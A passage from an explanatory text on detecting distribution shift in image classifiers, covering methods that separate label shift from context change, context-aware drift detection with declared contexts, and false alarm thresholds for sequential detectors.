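Tests on a classifier's outputs can also miss changes in context. Roschewitz and colleagues compared them with tests on features from networks that had learned from images without labels. The output tests worked better for changes in how common a condition was, and the feature tests worked better for changes in scanners or patients. With 250 mammography examinations, the output tests detected only 25% of the changes in scanner, while tests on features from trained networks detected at least 80%. These results probably differ from the earlier study's because rotating a picture disturbs a classifier much more than changing the scanner does.

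Their procedure combines both tests to identify the type of shift. If either test finds a difference, the procedure estimates the target's class frequencies and resamples the source images to match. If the features then no longer differ, it reports a label shift. If they still differ, the images within classes must have changed, and the procedure compares the outputs again. If the outputs differed before resampling but no longer do, it treats this as a sign that the class frequencies changed too. Otherwise it reports only a change in the images.

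In the nightfall example, the estimator returns 41% bicycles, so the developer resamples the source to 41%. The target images are still darker, which correctly indicates a change in context. But the share of "bicycle" answers is now 40% in both sets, so comparing only the answers would wrongly suggest that bicycles had become rarer as well. Roschewitz and colleagues compare the full distributions of the probabilities, which may still differ. They report that the procedure accurately separated the types of shift in chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images, using shifts they created by sampling real scans.

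### Declaring expected changes

A test that detects any change in the data is of little use when the data change every evening. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, give the example of a classifier for animal photographs. A batch taken at night may contain only wolves and owls, and an ordinary test would raise an alarm even though nothing is wrong. An owl in a daytime batch, however, might be worth an alarm. A less sensitive test would raise fewer alarms but would also miss real problems.

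The method lets the developer declare a context that may change, such as the time of day. It then tests only whether images from the same context have changed. In the running example, it would compare a night batch with the night images from the source. For a continuous context, such as the exact time, it gives more weight to pairs of images from similar times.

To test whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, the method repeatedly reassigns the images to "source" and "target" at random, with probabilities that depend on the context. For a night batch, a midnight picture is more likely than a noon picture to be assigned to the target. The method raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than almost all of the differences produced by these reassignments. Every context in the target must also occur in the source (the overlap condition), but the source may contain contexts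 that the target lacks.

The developer can also declare the classifier's predictions as the context, which permits changes in how often it predicts each class. Cobb and Van Looveren tested this on ImageNet photographs sorted into six broad categories. When the batches contained only some of the predicted categories, the method kept to the intended false alarm rate, while a simpler method that picked out comparable source images did not. The method also detected changes in the kinds of object within one or two categories more often than an ordinary test, but the two performed about equally well when three or more categories were affected.

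Declaring expected changes is easier than specifying every possible context, since the developer only has to name the aspects of context known to vary. But if the developer declares the time of day, a rise in night images to 50% raises no alarm, even though the classifier's accuracy has fallen by 10 points. The developer therefore has to measure accuracy at night separately. An undeclared change, such as fog on some of those nights, can still raise an alarm.

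A detector that runs continuously also needs a sensible limit on false alarms. If it tests the latest 500 images each time a new one arrives, consecutive tests share 499 images. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) notes that some detectors still use a threshold designed for a single test. This keeps the false alarm rate below the chosen limit, but in the paper's experiments the rate was orders of magnitude below it. A threshold this much stricter than intended makes real changes harder to detect.
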